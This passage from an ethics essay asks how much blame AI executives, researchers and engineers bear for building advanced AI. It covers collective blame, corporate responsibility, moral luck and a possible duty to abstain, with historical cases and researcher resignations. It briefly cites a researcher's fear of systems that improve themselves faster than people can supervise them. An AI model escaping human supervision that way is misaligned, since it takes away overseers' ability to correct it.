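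The formula also works poorly for people who are easy to replace. If the company would replace any engineer who left, each engineer's δ is zero, and so is her degree of blameworthiness, while the industry's is still 0.162. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem with fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. Each may rightly think that the others will overfish whatever he does, so each gets a very low degree, although the group's is close to 1.

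They suggest distributing the group's blame using an earlier measure by Hana Chockler and Halpern, which gives a person a value of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make her choice decisive. Suppose a project has 1,000 engineers and needs at least 900. A hundred others would have to leave before one more departure stopped it, so each engineer gets 1/101, or about 0.01. These values add up to nearly 10, so they can't be shares of a fixed amount of blame. That seems right, since two people who commit a murder together don't each deserve only half the blame of someone who murders alone.

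### The executive, the researcher and the engineer

The chief executive of a leading AI company has the weakest excuses. He has often said publicly that the danger is serious, he can slow the work down himself, and he can afford to lose his job. He can't plead that he played a small part. His best excuse is that he sincerely believes taking the risk is right, but how much this excuses him depends on how honestly he has tested that belief against criticism and considered whether his financial interest biases it. If he has done this well, he deserves less blame than a rival who thinks taking the risk is wrong and does it for the money.

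A senior capability researcher often understands the technical dangers better than the chief executive does. She is hard to replace and has plenty of other job offers, so neither ignorance nor pressure helps her much. But she can't halt the company, and that lowers her share of the blame. If she warns the public, as Hubinger did, she gives up any claim to ignorance, but she also shows some regard for the people at risk. It would be perverse to think better of a colleague who knew just as much and kept quiet. (Hubinger's own work is safety research, so the assumption that building is wrong doesn't show that he acts wrongly.)

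A junior engineer who maintains one piece of software may know little about the wider risk, and may reasonably trust senior colleagues who say the company is careful. If he quit, he would change little and might lose a lot. He probably deserves only slight blame at first. But the warnings are public and easy to find, so his excuse gets weaker the longer he stays without looking into them.

### Blaming the company

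Even if everyone involved had a good excuse, we might still be able to blame the company. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends this idea in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). One of his examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it, but the courts convicted nobody.

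Pettit thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options on the evidence, and can act on its judgement. A company can meet these conditions through its procedures, and its judgements can differ from those of its members. To adapt one of his examples, suppose three directors agree that their company should pause only if the danger is serious, a pause would reduce it, and the company could afford one.

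| | Is the danger serious? | Would a pause reduce it? | Could the company afford it? | Should it pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director votes consistently, and each may have a reasonable though mistaken view on one question. But if the company settles every question by majority vote, it accepts all three reasons for pausing and still carries on. We can criticise the company for ignoring its own conclusions, even though no director ignored theirs.

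In practice some individual will usually share the blame, because any director could add up the votes and point out the contradiction, and somebody chose the voting procedure. Pettit doesn't think that blaming a company excuses its members. The case shows only that the blame we assign to individuals may not account for everything the company did wrong.

The AI industry as a whole is harder to blame in this way, because it has no board and no procedure for making decisions. The 0.162 in the earlier table is for a group that can't yet choose to stop. Pettit suggests that holding a loose group responsible can give its members a reason to organise so that the group can act. Executives who say no company can slow down alone could try to set up a body that would let them all slow down together, and we can blame them individually if they don't try.

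## Should people who think it wrong blame those who build it?

A chief executive may deserve blame for building advanced AI, but it may still be a bad idea for a particular critic to blame him. The critic may be in no position to do it, or may only make him more stubborn. Conversely, shaming a junior engineer who has a good excuse might get her to resign, but that wouldn't show that she deserved it. So people who are sure the work is wrong still have to decide how to treat those who do it.

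### The argument under Soares's post

Some people who think building advanced AI is wrong argued online in 2025 about whether to blame those who build it, under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025). Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, urged people who fear AI to say so plainly. He argued that someone who thinks it may kill everyone shouldn't talk to a senator only about terrorists and bioweapons. Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which he said people can do politely. He would even count it as courageous for developers to admit that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, but that they are trying to build it because they'd do it better than the next person.

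Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, replied that this didn't go far enough. He wanted critics to shun the people who build advanced AI, including safety researchers at the companies, and to call them evil. Later, critics would offer a way back to those who blow the whistle. Miller had predicted something similar in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), but there he took no position on whether it would be good.

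Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining at Anthropic, thought "evil" was a poor description of his colleagues. He wrote that most people at AI companies fall somewhere between unremarkable people who tell themselves a vague story about doing good and principled people doing their best to improve the world. He thought working there took less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company, though the effects could be much worse. Miller called this special pleading, saying that tobacco kills about 8 million people a year and superintelligence could kill about 8 billion.

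On Miller's figures, a 0.1% chance of extinction equals a year of tobacco in expected deaths, and a 10% chance equals a century of it. That is a strong argument about how harmful the work is, but Thomas had already granted that the effects could be worse. He was talking about people's characters, and he replied that it makes no sense to judge them by a calculation whose premises those people don't accept. He added that people who promoted communism in the late 19th century weren't unusually evil.

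| | Miller | Thomas |
|---|---|---|
| **Is capability work wrong?** | Yes, because it recklessly endangers everyone. | Probably bad for the world at other companies. At Anthropic he thinks it lowers the risk, with about a 25% chance that this is a terrible mistake. |
| **Do the staff deserve blame?** | Yes. They have heard the warnings, and their own chief executives have acknowledged the danger. | Often, for something like negligence or wilful ignorance, which can be a serious failing. |
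| **Are they bad people?** | Yes. | A few are, but most are not. |
| **Would it help to call them evil?** | Yes. It would take away their status and prepare the ground for laws. | No. It would sound dishonest to anyone who had met them. |

They disagree less about blame than the word "evil" suggests, and most about character and tactics. Thomas is more convincing on character. Taking a job at an AI company, even if it is gravely wrong, is weak evidence of how someone treats people in the rest of her life. Another participant recalled a Talmud story in which Rabbi Meir prays for the hooligans in his neighbourhood to die. His wife, Berurya, points out that the psalm he relies on is a prayer for an end to sins, not to sinners.

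Miller's point about knowledge is still a problem for Thomas, because he shares the worrying beliefs. He puts a one-in-four chance on his own work being immensely harmful. His justification is that Anthropic makes people safer on balance, and if that fails, his only excuse is that he honestly tried to work it out. There is some sign that he has tried, since he says he still spends time on the question and would like to have the virtue of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the Manhattan Project once his reason for joining it had gone.

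Thomas also suggested that most people in his colleagues' place would fail to engage properly with the arguments. One participant objected that most people never take jobs with so much power over others, and that those who seek such power have a special duty to check that they are using it well. This seems right, and that duty makes a failure to engage worse, but it does not make such failures rare.

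### Deserved blame and useful blame

Miller wants developers to feel ashamed mainly so that they stop. On a desert account of blame, however, someone who does wrong without an excuse deserves blame because of what he did, even if blaming him achieves nothing.

Forward-looking accounts justify blame by its effects. The simplest version, which the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended in 1961, treats blame as a way of influencing behaviour. Suppose a junior engineer would resign if her friends disapproved, but nothing anyone said would influence her chief executive. On this view, critics should shame the engineer and leave the executive alone, even though he deserves far more blame.

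Manuel Vargas avoids this in *Building Better Beings* (2013) by considering the effects of the whole practice of blaming instead of each act of blame. He argues that holding one another responsible makes us better at noticing moral reasons and acting on them. A practice of punishing people with good excuses wouldn't teach anyone to pay attention to those reasons. So Vargas can tell critics not to shame the engineer, even if shaming her would work. He largely agrees with desert theorists about whom to blame, though for different reasons.

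Victoria McGeer, who also defends forward-looking blame, focuses more on how it affects the person blamed. When we blame someone, we treat him as able to understand our complaint and do better, and she thinks this treatment can help him develop those abilities. Her view favours telling a developer "you know this could kill my children, and you haven't asked me" over telling him "you are evil". He can try to answer the complaint about consent, but he can say little in reply to the insult. Miller allows for redemption, but only after months of shame and ostracism.

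Even if a developer deserves blame, nobody is obliged to express it. Critics who think blame must be deserved can therefore consider consequences when choosing what to say. Their approach conflicts with the consequence-based one mainly when shaming people who don't deserve it would be effective, and critics who accept Vargas's version of the consequence-based approach have a reason not to shame those people.

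### What stigma has achieved elsewhere

In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, Miller describes how stigma could deprive the field of researchers, funding and suppliers. Researchers would move to gaming or cybersecurity because they are used to being admired and have no experience of being hated. Investors would sell, and suppliers from cloud companies to caterers would refuse to serve AI companies. Laws restricting AI would then be easier to pass, as were laws against chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s.

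These are predictions, and the precedents are hard to interpret. Governments both condemned and banned chemical weapons and cloning, so we can't tell how much the condemnation did by itself. Few people made a living from either, which also helped. AI companies, by contrast, have hundreds of millions of users, and most of their staff have friends who admire what they do.

Tobacco isn't an encouraging precedent for Miller, since it still kills 8 million people a year after decades of stigma. Smoking has fallen sharply in many rich countries, but they also taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking indoors. The comparison with AI is imperfect too. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, recalls that American cigarette executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to call for more research instead of attacking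 the scientific findings directly. He argues that AI companies do something radically different by flooding the public with talk of future risks. Campaigners can shame a company by revealing a danger it hid, but that is harder when its chief executive talks about the danger in interviews.

Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that pension funds and similar institutions held fewer shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies than in comparable firms, and that those shares earned higher returns. The companies survived, but the higher returns are what we'd expect if stigma made it more expensive for them to raise money. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi (2017) instead explain the returns by ordinary features of the companies, such as high profitability.

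The closest case to AI research may be Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in it, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. So moral pressure can change what a leading AI company does, at least when the company's own staff apply it to one project. But other contractors carried on with Maven, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

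None of these campaigns tried to ostracize individual researchers. Physicists did shun Edward Teller, who championed the hydrogen bomb, but mainly because he testified against his colleague Robert Oppenheimer at a 1954 security hearing. Teller continued to work on weapons afterward. A commenter on Soares's post said that campaigns against weapons and fossil fuels had targeted companies and their leaders, so nobody really knows what attacking researchers would do.

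The same participant thought that calling people evil works only once most of the public already agrees. Before that, it forces onlookers to choose between the accuser and the accused, and they may well find the accuser more unpleasant. Miller answered that most people are already worried about AI but don't realise how many others are. In a survey quoted in the discussion, 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12% disagreed. But Altman signed a statement with nearly the same wording, so people can agree with it without thinking that a neighbour who works at OpenAI is evil.

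Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI and was one of the targets of the criticism, wrote that the discussion, in which somebody had brought up Adolf Eichmann, did not make him want to talk to people who held such views. He is only one person, and people who feel insulted may still change their minds later, but he is the sort of employee that critics should most want to reach.

Stigma may also drive out the wrong people. Scott Alexander has warned that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those most capable of feeling shame. The same could happen within a company. Suppose 30 of its 100 researchers worry about the danger. If half of those 30 leave because of the stigma but only a tenth of the others do, 78 people remain and 15 of them are worried. Losing 22 researchers may slow the company down, but the worried share has fallen from 30% to 19%. If it then hires 22 people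 who don't mind the stigma, it has 100 researchers again, with only 15% worried.

There is fair evidence that public disapproval can help bring in laws and sometimes stop a project, but hardly any evidence that calling researchers evil makes them quit. Critics who want results would do better to condemn the work openly and direct personal blame at executives and at particular acts, such as breaking a safety promise.

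### Who is entitled to complain

People often answer blame by asking what gives the critic the right. Philosophers call this right "standing", and a critic can lack it even if everything she says is true. A stranger who scolds a man for forgetting his wife's birthday may be correct, but it is none of her business. AI developers can't tell a critic the same thing if they are endangering everyone, because she is one of the people in danger.

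AI developers can more plausibly accuse their critics of hypocrisy. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen distinguishes two ways to silence a critic. You can say that he does the same thing himself, or that he is involved in what he condemns. Few critics of AI companies train large models, so they rarely face the first charge. But many pay for chatbots or own shares in Microsoft and Nvidia through a pension, which exposes them to the second. When Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022, much of the money came from people connected with effective altruism, a charitable movement that gives high priority to AI risk. An investor who hoped to get rich from the company can't easily accuse its engineers of betraying humanity.

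R. Jay Wallace, an American philosopher, argues that hypocritical blame is wrong because the hypocrite exposes other people to criticism while protecting himself from it, as if his interests mattered more than theirs. On this view, the investor can recover his standing to blame by judging himself as harshly as he judges the engineers. He could admit that he helped to fund the danger, sell his shares and say what he now thinks. Others, such as Macalester Bell, doubt that hypocrites lose their standing, since their complaints can still be accurate and do some good.

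The charge of hypocrisy is weaker against ordinary users. A woman who pays $20 a month for a chatbot contributes a little, like each of Glover's bandits with his one bean, but she has much less influence than someone who designs the next model. She can fairly criticise the designer if she accepts a small share of the blame. Hypocrisy also doesn't show that a critic is wrong, since a smoker can correctly warn that cigarettes kill.

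Miller accuses critics of a different kind of hypocrisy. He thinks that if they say developers are risking children's lives but refuse to call them evil, the public will conclude that the critics don't really believe in the danger. He may be right about the public's reaction, but the critics' position is consistent, because an act can be terrible even if the person who does it is partly excused or is decent in most other ways.

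### The Trinity test and moral luck

The fear that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere began with Edward Teller, who suggested in 1942 that the heat could set off a reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe calculated that it almost certainly wouldn't, and the physicists went ahead with the test, which they called Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton had been prepared to stop if the chance of disaster was above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk at that limit comes to 6,900 expected deaths. (Bethe maintained that there was never any real chance of it.)

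As with the driver at the empty junction, the safe outcome doesn't show that the physicists were right to go ahead, and their evidence may have been weaker than it looked. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is mistaken may matter more. Suppose one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and that an error would leave a 1% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster from this source alone is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit.

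Scientists from the same laboratory, Los Alamos, made an error like this in 1954. They expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of about six million tons of TNT. The explosion was two and a half times as powerful, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout poisoned people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. If the scientists were equally careful both times, it seems unfair to blame only the ones who got it wrong.

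Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. Suppose two drivers each run a red light through inattention. One gets a ticket, and the other kills a child who is crossing. Most people blame the second driver much more, though the only difference was outside the drivers' control. In *Moral luck in investment contexts* (2023), Raphael Max and Matthias Uhl found that people also judged the same investment less moral if it lost money, and were then more inclined to call it gambling. We should expect the public to call AI developers visionaries if things go well and gamblers if they don't, even if the risk was the same.

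Michael Zimmerman separates how much someone is to blame from how many things he is to blame for. He holds that the driver who kills the child is responsible for more, because he is responsible for a death, but isn't a worse driver or any more blameworthy. Susan Wolf adds that outsiders should blame the two drivers equally, but that the unlucky one ought to feel worse, because a decent person doesn't treat a death he caused as somebody else's misfortune. On this view, AI developers who recklessly risk everyone's lives deserve the same blame whether or not disaster follows.

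Williams would probably resist part of that. He imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. Nobody can know in advance whether he will produce great art, and Williams thinks only success can justify the choice, at least to the painter himself. The founder of an AI company may likewise feel that curing cancer would justify the choice to build it. But Williams allows that the painter's family may still have a grievance, however good the paintings are. The people whose lives the founder risked without asking may have one too.

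Luck also affects who has to make such choices. Nagel mentions a man who leads a harmless life in Argentina, but who might have become a concentration camp officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930. Most critics of AI companies have never had to turn down an offer of a million dollars a year to work at one, so they should be modest about what they would have done. But if this difference in luck were enough to clear the people who accepted of blame, it would also clear almost everyone who ever gave in to temptation.

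If advanced AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to blame its developers. By contrast, a driver who kills a child leaves witnesses, and people could demand an explanation after the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Anyone who waits for the outcome before assigning blame will judge only the gambles with extinction that people survived, and will be tempted to excuse all of them. If reckless developers are to hear that they deserve blame for risking extinction, someone has to tell them before the outcome is known.

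## Do researchers have a duty to abstain from capability work?

Blame concerns what people have already done, but a researcher who works at an AI company, or has an offer from one, has to decide what to do next. Hearing that she would deserve only a little blame doesn't help her much, because she needs to know whether she should do the work at all.

Whether a company is right to build advanced AI doesn't settle whether a researcher is right to work there. The company can act wrongly while its canteen staff do nothing wrong. And even if Anthropic makes people safer overall, as Amodei believes, some of the jobs there may do more harm than good.

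### The argument for abstaining

The best argument for a duty to abstain has three premises:

1. It is wrong to contribute to an unjustified risk of serious harm to other people if one can decline at a bearable cost.
2. Building advanced AI imposes such a risk, and capability work contributes to it.
3. A researcher can decline to do capability work at a bearable cost.
4. So a researcher ought to decline to do capability work.

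The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Many people will reject the claim that the risk is unjustified, because they accept Amodei's defence or something like Bostrom's. Even if they are wrong, it isn't obvious that one researcher's work adds enough to the risk to matter, or that she can give it up without too great a sacrifice.

### How small a contribution counts?

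Taken literally, the rule against contributing forbids far too much. A baker who delivers sandwiches to OpenAI contributes something, as does anyone whose taxes pay for computer science degrees. Glover's bandit example shows that we can't dismiss small contributions, but we can still ask how large they are.

Suppose 10,000 people do capability work, and a year of their combined effort brings advanced AI a year closer. An average researcher then brings it forward by about 53 minutes for each year she works. As before, suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Losing one day of safety research adds about 0.0055 percentage points to the risk, or roughly 440,000 expected deaths, so losing 53 minutes adds about 16,000.

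Advanced AI that arrives sooner might also save lives. About 170,000 people now die each day. If AI ended all disease and ageing, with an 80% chance of going well, arriving 53 minutes earlier would prevent about 5,000 expected deaths. That leaves a net increase of about 11,000 expected deaths from one researcher's year of work. If she quit and her company replaced her with someone almost as good, so that only a tenth of the effect was due to her, the figure would still be 1,100.

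I̶t would be foolish to take these numbers literally.

The headcount is made up, and a few researchers contribute far more than the average. If safety research made no progress in the meantime, capability work would instead save more people than it endangered. But even a tiny share of a risk to eight billion people can be large in human terms.

Andy Matuschak, who designs software for reading and learning, asked friends in San Francisco whether he should build on AI models. One told him that he wasn't important enough for his work to matter, he recounts in *Ethics of AI-based invention* (Matuschak, 2023). He roughly agreed about his direct effect, but young designers copy him, start-ups turn his ideas into products, and those products attract investors who don't share his scruples. He decided to avoid hype, and not to release anything built on AI unless he expected it to do significant good.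 He wrote that he wouldn't be comfortable working on AI capabilities directly.

### Publishing and teaching

People who publish a discovery may contribute more to the outcome than people who use it. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about measurements suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, because he feared a German bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway. Joliot-Curie wasn't building a weapon, but he couldn't choose who read his work, and within days of the group's April paper, scientists in Germany had written to their government about the uses of uranium.

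The philosopher John Forge makes a similar point about weapons in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021). He thinks that harming people, or providing the means to harm them, is justified only if it prevents at least as much harm. On this view, Soviet factories were justified in supplying T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion. But a design outlives the war it was meant for, and Soviet forces later used T-34s against protesters in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956. Since no designer can foresee all such uses, Forge concludes that nobody should do weapons research.

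That last step does not follow. A designer who can't foresee every use of a weapon may still have good reason to think it will prevent more harm than it causes, just as we can judge a medicine without knowing everyone who will take it.

Forge's argument also doesn't apply straightforwardly to AI. His opponent, Jai Galliott, objects that it would condemn car designers, since cars kill people too. Forge replies that designers are responsible for an artefact's primary purpose, which is what they design it to do. A truck's primary purpose is to haul goods, even if a terrorist drives one into a crowd, whereas a weapon's is to kill or harm. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, is more like the truck, because nobody designs one to kill everyone.

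However, the case for abstaining from AI work doesn't depend on the work having a harmful purpose. The taxi driver who jumps the gap, for example, only wants to save time. Forge's distinction between an object and a design does carry over to AI. A company can switch off a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a training method it has published.

Teaching usually contributes much less to AI capabilities than research does. Most people who take an introductory course in machine learning never work on frontier models, and those who do could have learned the basics from a textbook. If a lecturer trains a company's staff in unpublished methods for large models, the lecturer's contribution is closer to a researcher's.

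### What declining costs

The harm a researcher would suffer by declining capability work can matter in two ways. If declining would ruin her, the work may be permissible for her, and then she has no duty to abstain. If the harm would be less serious, the work is still wrong, but she may have a partial excuse.

Most capability researchers at leading companies are in neither position, because they can afford to leave. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He gave those up but kept his shares in OpenAI, so the sacrifice was real and also bearable.

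Leaving capability work is harder for a doctoral student whose whole training is in language models, and she may need a year to do it. A duty to abstain can allow for that, provided she spends the year looking for other work.

### If she thinks the risk is low

Some researchers would abstain from capability work if they believed the danger was serious, but they don't believe it is. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds Coxon's account of the companies' thinking plausible and disturbing. The article also expresses doubt that anyone has a sound basis for putting a probability on extinction.

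That doubt doesn't help a researcher who is confident that the risk is tiny, because if the high estimates are guesswork, so is hers. She also knows that many qualified people disagree with her. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan (2026) cites in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Suppose she puts it at 0.1% and gives her own view nine times as much weight as theirs. Her estimate should then be (0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.59%, nearly six times her original estimate.

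If the evidence supports a researcher's low estimate of the risk, the risk may be justified and she has no duty to abstain. If it doesn't, her work is wrong in the evidence-relative sense, even if she is sincere. She can't be sure which is true, so she owes other people some care in forming her opinion. She should read the best case against her view and decide in advance what would change her mind. For instance, she could reasonably tell a colleague what kind of incident would make her stop, and ask the colleague to hold her to it.

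### Which jobs would the duty cover?

Job titles are a poor guide to how much someone contributes. The table lists five kinds of work, graded on the assumption that building advanced AI is currently wrong.

| Work | How it contributes | Is there a duty to decline it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining frontier models | It makes the most capable general models more capable. | Yes. This is the clearest case. |
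| Making computing more efficient | It lets companies train a more powerful model for the same money. | Yes, if the method works for large general models. |
| Recruitment for a frontier company | It can bring new people into capability work. | Usually, if the recruiter hires capability researchers. |
| Product engineering | It earns money that may pay for the next model. | Sometimes. The case is stronger at a company that trains frontier models. |
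| Narrow medical AI | It contributes little, unless it produces methods that also improve general models. | Usually not. |

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. It was Coxon's job at both companies. Work on efficiency sounds more innocent, but it may matter more. If the computing power behind leading models grows fourfold each year, a method that cuts the cost of training by 10% is worth about four weeks of that growth. If its inventor publishes it, every company gets the four weeks, including the reckless ones. (Others might have found the same method soon afterwards, in which case the gain is temporary.)

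A recruiter does no research or engineering, so she doesn't do capability work in the strict sense. But if she persuades 20 physicists a year to take up pretraining, she may speed up the field more than any one of them does. If she only hires people away from rivals, she may hardly speed it up.

Product engineers vary most in how much they contribute to advanced AI. Someone who improves a chatbot's subscription page at OpenAI helps fund the next training run. Someone at a small firm who builds a reading tool on a rented model, as Matuschak considered doing, contributes only the fees her firm pays. A hospital engineer who trains a program to find tumours in scans has little to do with superintelligence, though she also works in AI.

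Some safety research also makes models more powerful, as Matuschak warns, so a researcher can't fulfill the duty to abstain just by moving to a safety team. Whether safety work does enough good to outweigh this effect is a separate question.

### Scientists who abstained

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By his own account, he was shocked that March to hear the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When he learned late that year that Germany had given up its bomb programme, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve.

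The project went on without him. The authorities suspected him of spying and asked him not to tell colleagues his reasons, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland. He heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Afterwards he turned to medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

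Rotblat resembles an AI researcher who joined a company only because a worse one might win. Such a researcher ought to keep checking whether that reason still holds, which Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had failed to do. But Rotblat could leave with a clear conscience because Germany had given up its bomb project. In AI the rivals are still racing, so his example supports leaving only if the race doesn't justify the work or if the rivals agree to stop. His silent exit also seems to have had no effect on the bomb, and whatever good he did for disarmament came from his later work.

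Molecular biologists once agreed to pause some of their own research. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues, several of whom did this kind of work, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

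As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They kept the most dangerous experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents didn't happen. By 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

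Asilomar shows that scientists can pause promising work before anyone is hurt without losing its benefits. It is a less useful guide to what AI companies will do. Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and most depended on public grants, so a funder could enforce the rules. Hardly anyone stood to lose a fortune by pausing. The biologists also knew roughly what a safe experiment would look like, whereas Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

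The closest match to the danger from AI may be mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. In principle, scientists could build a bacterium out of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that predators might be unable to attack it. It could then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants. The scientists asked researchers not to make mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

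Creating a mirror bacterium even once, like creating superintelligence, could be irreversible and endanger everyone. The scientists who opposed it didn't object to making individual mirror molecules, which might become good medicines. Similarly, one can oppose superintelligence and still build programs that read medical scans. But a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and offered few benefits that the molecules couldn't provide, and no industry depended on it. AI researchers would have to give up something that is already making their employers rich and might do enormous good.

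Bill Joy had much less success with a much more ambitious proposal. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems when he published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines would be able to copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could cause a catastrophe. He proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and that scientists and engineers adopt a strict code of conduct similar to doctors' Hippocratic oath.

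Many people discussed Joy's essay, but no field gave up its research, and the American government began a large national programme in nanotechnology the same year. Joy had foreseen the danger of software that improves and copies itself, which is much of what people now fear about AI. But he named whole fields, most of whose work was harmless, and he couldn't point to a particular experiment that a particular person should refuse. Berg's letter and the warning about mirror life could point to such experiments. Researchers could follow a call to stop pretraining frontier models, but a call to stop "AI research" is too broad to follow.

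### Researchers who left AI companies

Coxon came closer than most to acting on a duty to abstain. According to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One*, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and then left the industry. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to. He feared systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and didn't think that current models could cause extinction.

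He objected mainly to who was deciding. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes a post in which he called entering the race to superintelligence "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". In the same thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, he argued that anyone who tries to rush alignment should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists. He thought recent incidents had made agreements between American companies more feasible, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

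However, he didn't tell other researchers to resign, but asked whether they should shrug and say it was happening anyway, or use the moment to "call for different conditions", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* puts it in English. A researcher could do that by refusing to work on a particular training run or threatening to leave with her colleagues.

People leave AI companies for different reasons, and only some of them support a duty to abstain. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how it affected the company. He said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly. He also told *The New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. Daniel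 Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later said it wouldn't enforce such agreements.)

Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. He objected to his employer rather than to AI development as a whole. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, hoping to study poetry. His letter, which Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocks for its vagueness, said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people there, himself included, to let their values govern what they did. Since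 he did safety research, a duty to abstain from capability work wouldn't have required him to leave.

One way to separate these motives is to ask whether the person would have stayed if free to speak openly. Hinton might have, since he said he left so that he could speak freely. Someone who thinks the work itself is wrong would leave anyway. Coxon seems to be in this second group, because he says he at first decided only to leave, because "I can't be part of this anymore", and went public afterwards. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the word "whistleblower" because he disclosed no company secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private.

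Whether a researcher leaves in order to speak out or to avoid taking part in the work matters in practice. Laws that protect employees who speak out would remove the first reason for leaving but not the second. A researcher who leaves for the first reason also has to say something afterward, while one who leaves for the second can go quietly, as Rotblat did.

Coxon's announcement probably mattered far more than the loss of his labour. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, counts 169 million views within five days, against about 6 million for Leike's resignation and 1 million for Sharma's, and credits the difference to senior colleagues who confirmed what Coxon said. *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a surge in demands for regulation. But the summer's hacks and the July letter from AI staff had already made people more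 receptive, so we can't tell how much he added. Most resignations probably won't get a similar response.

### The case against a duty

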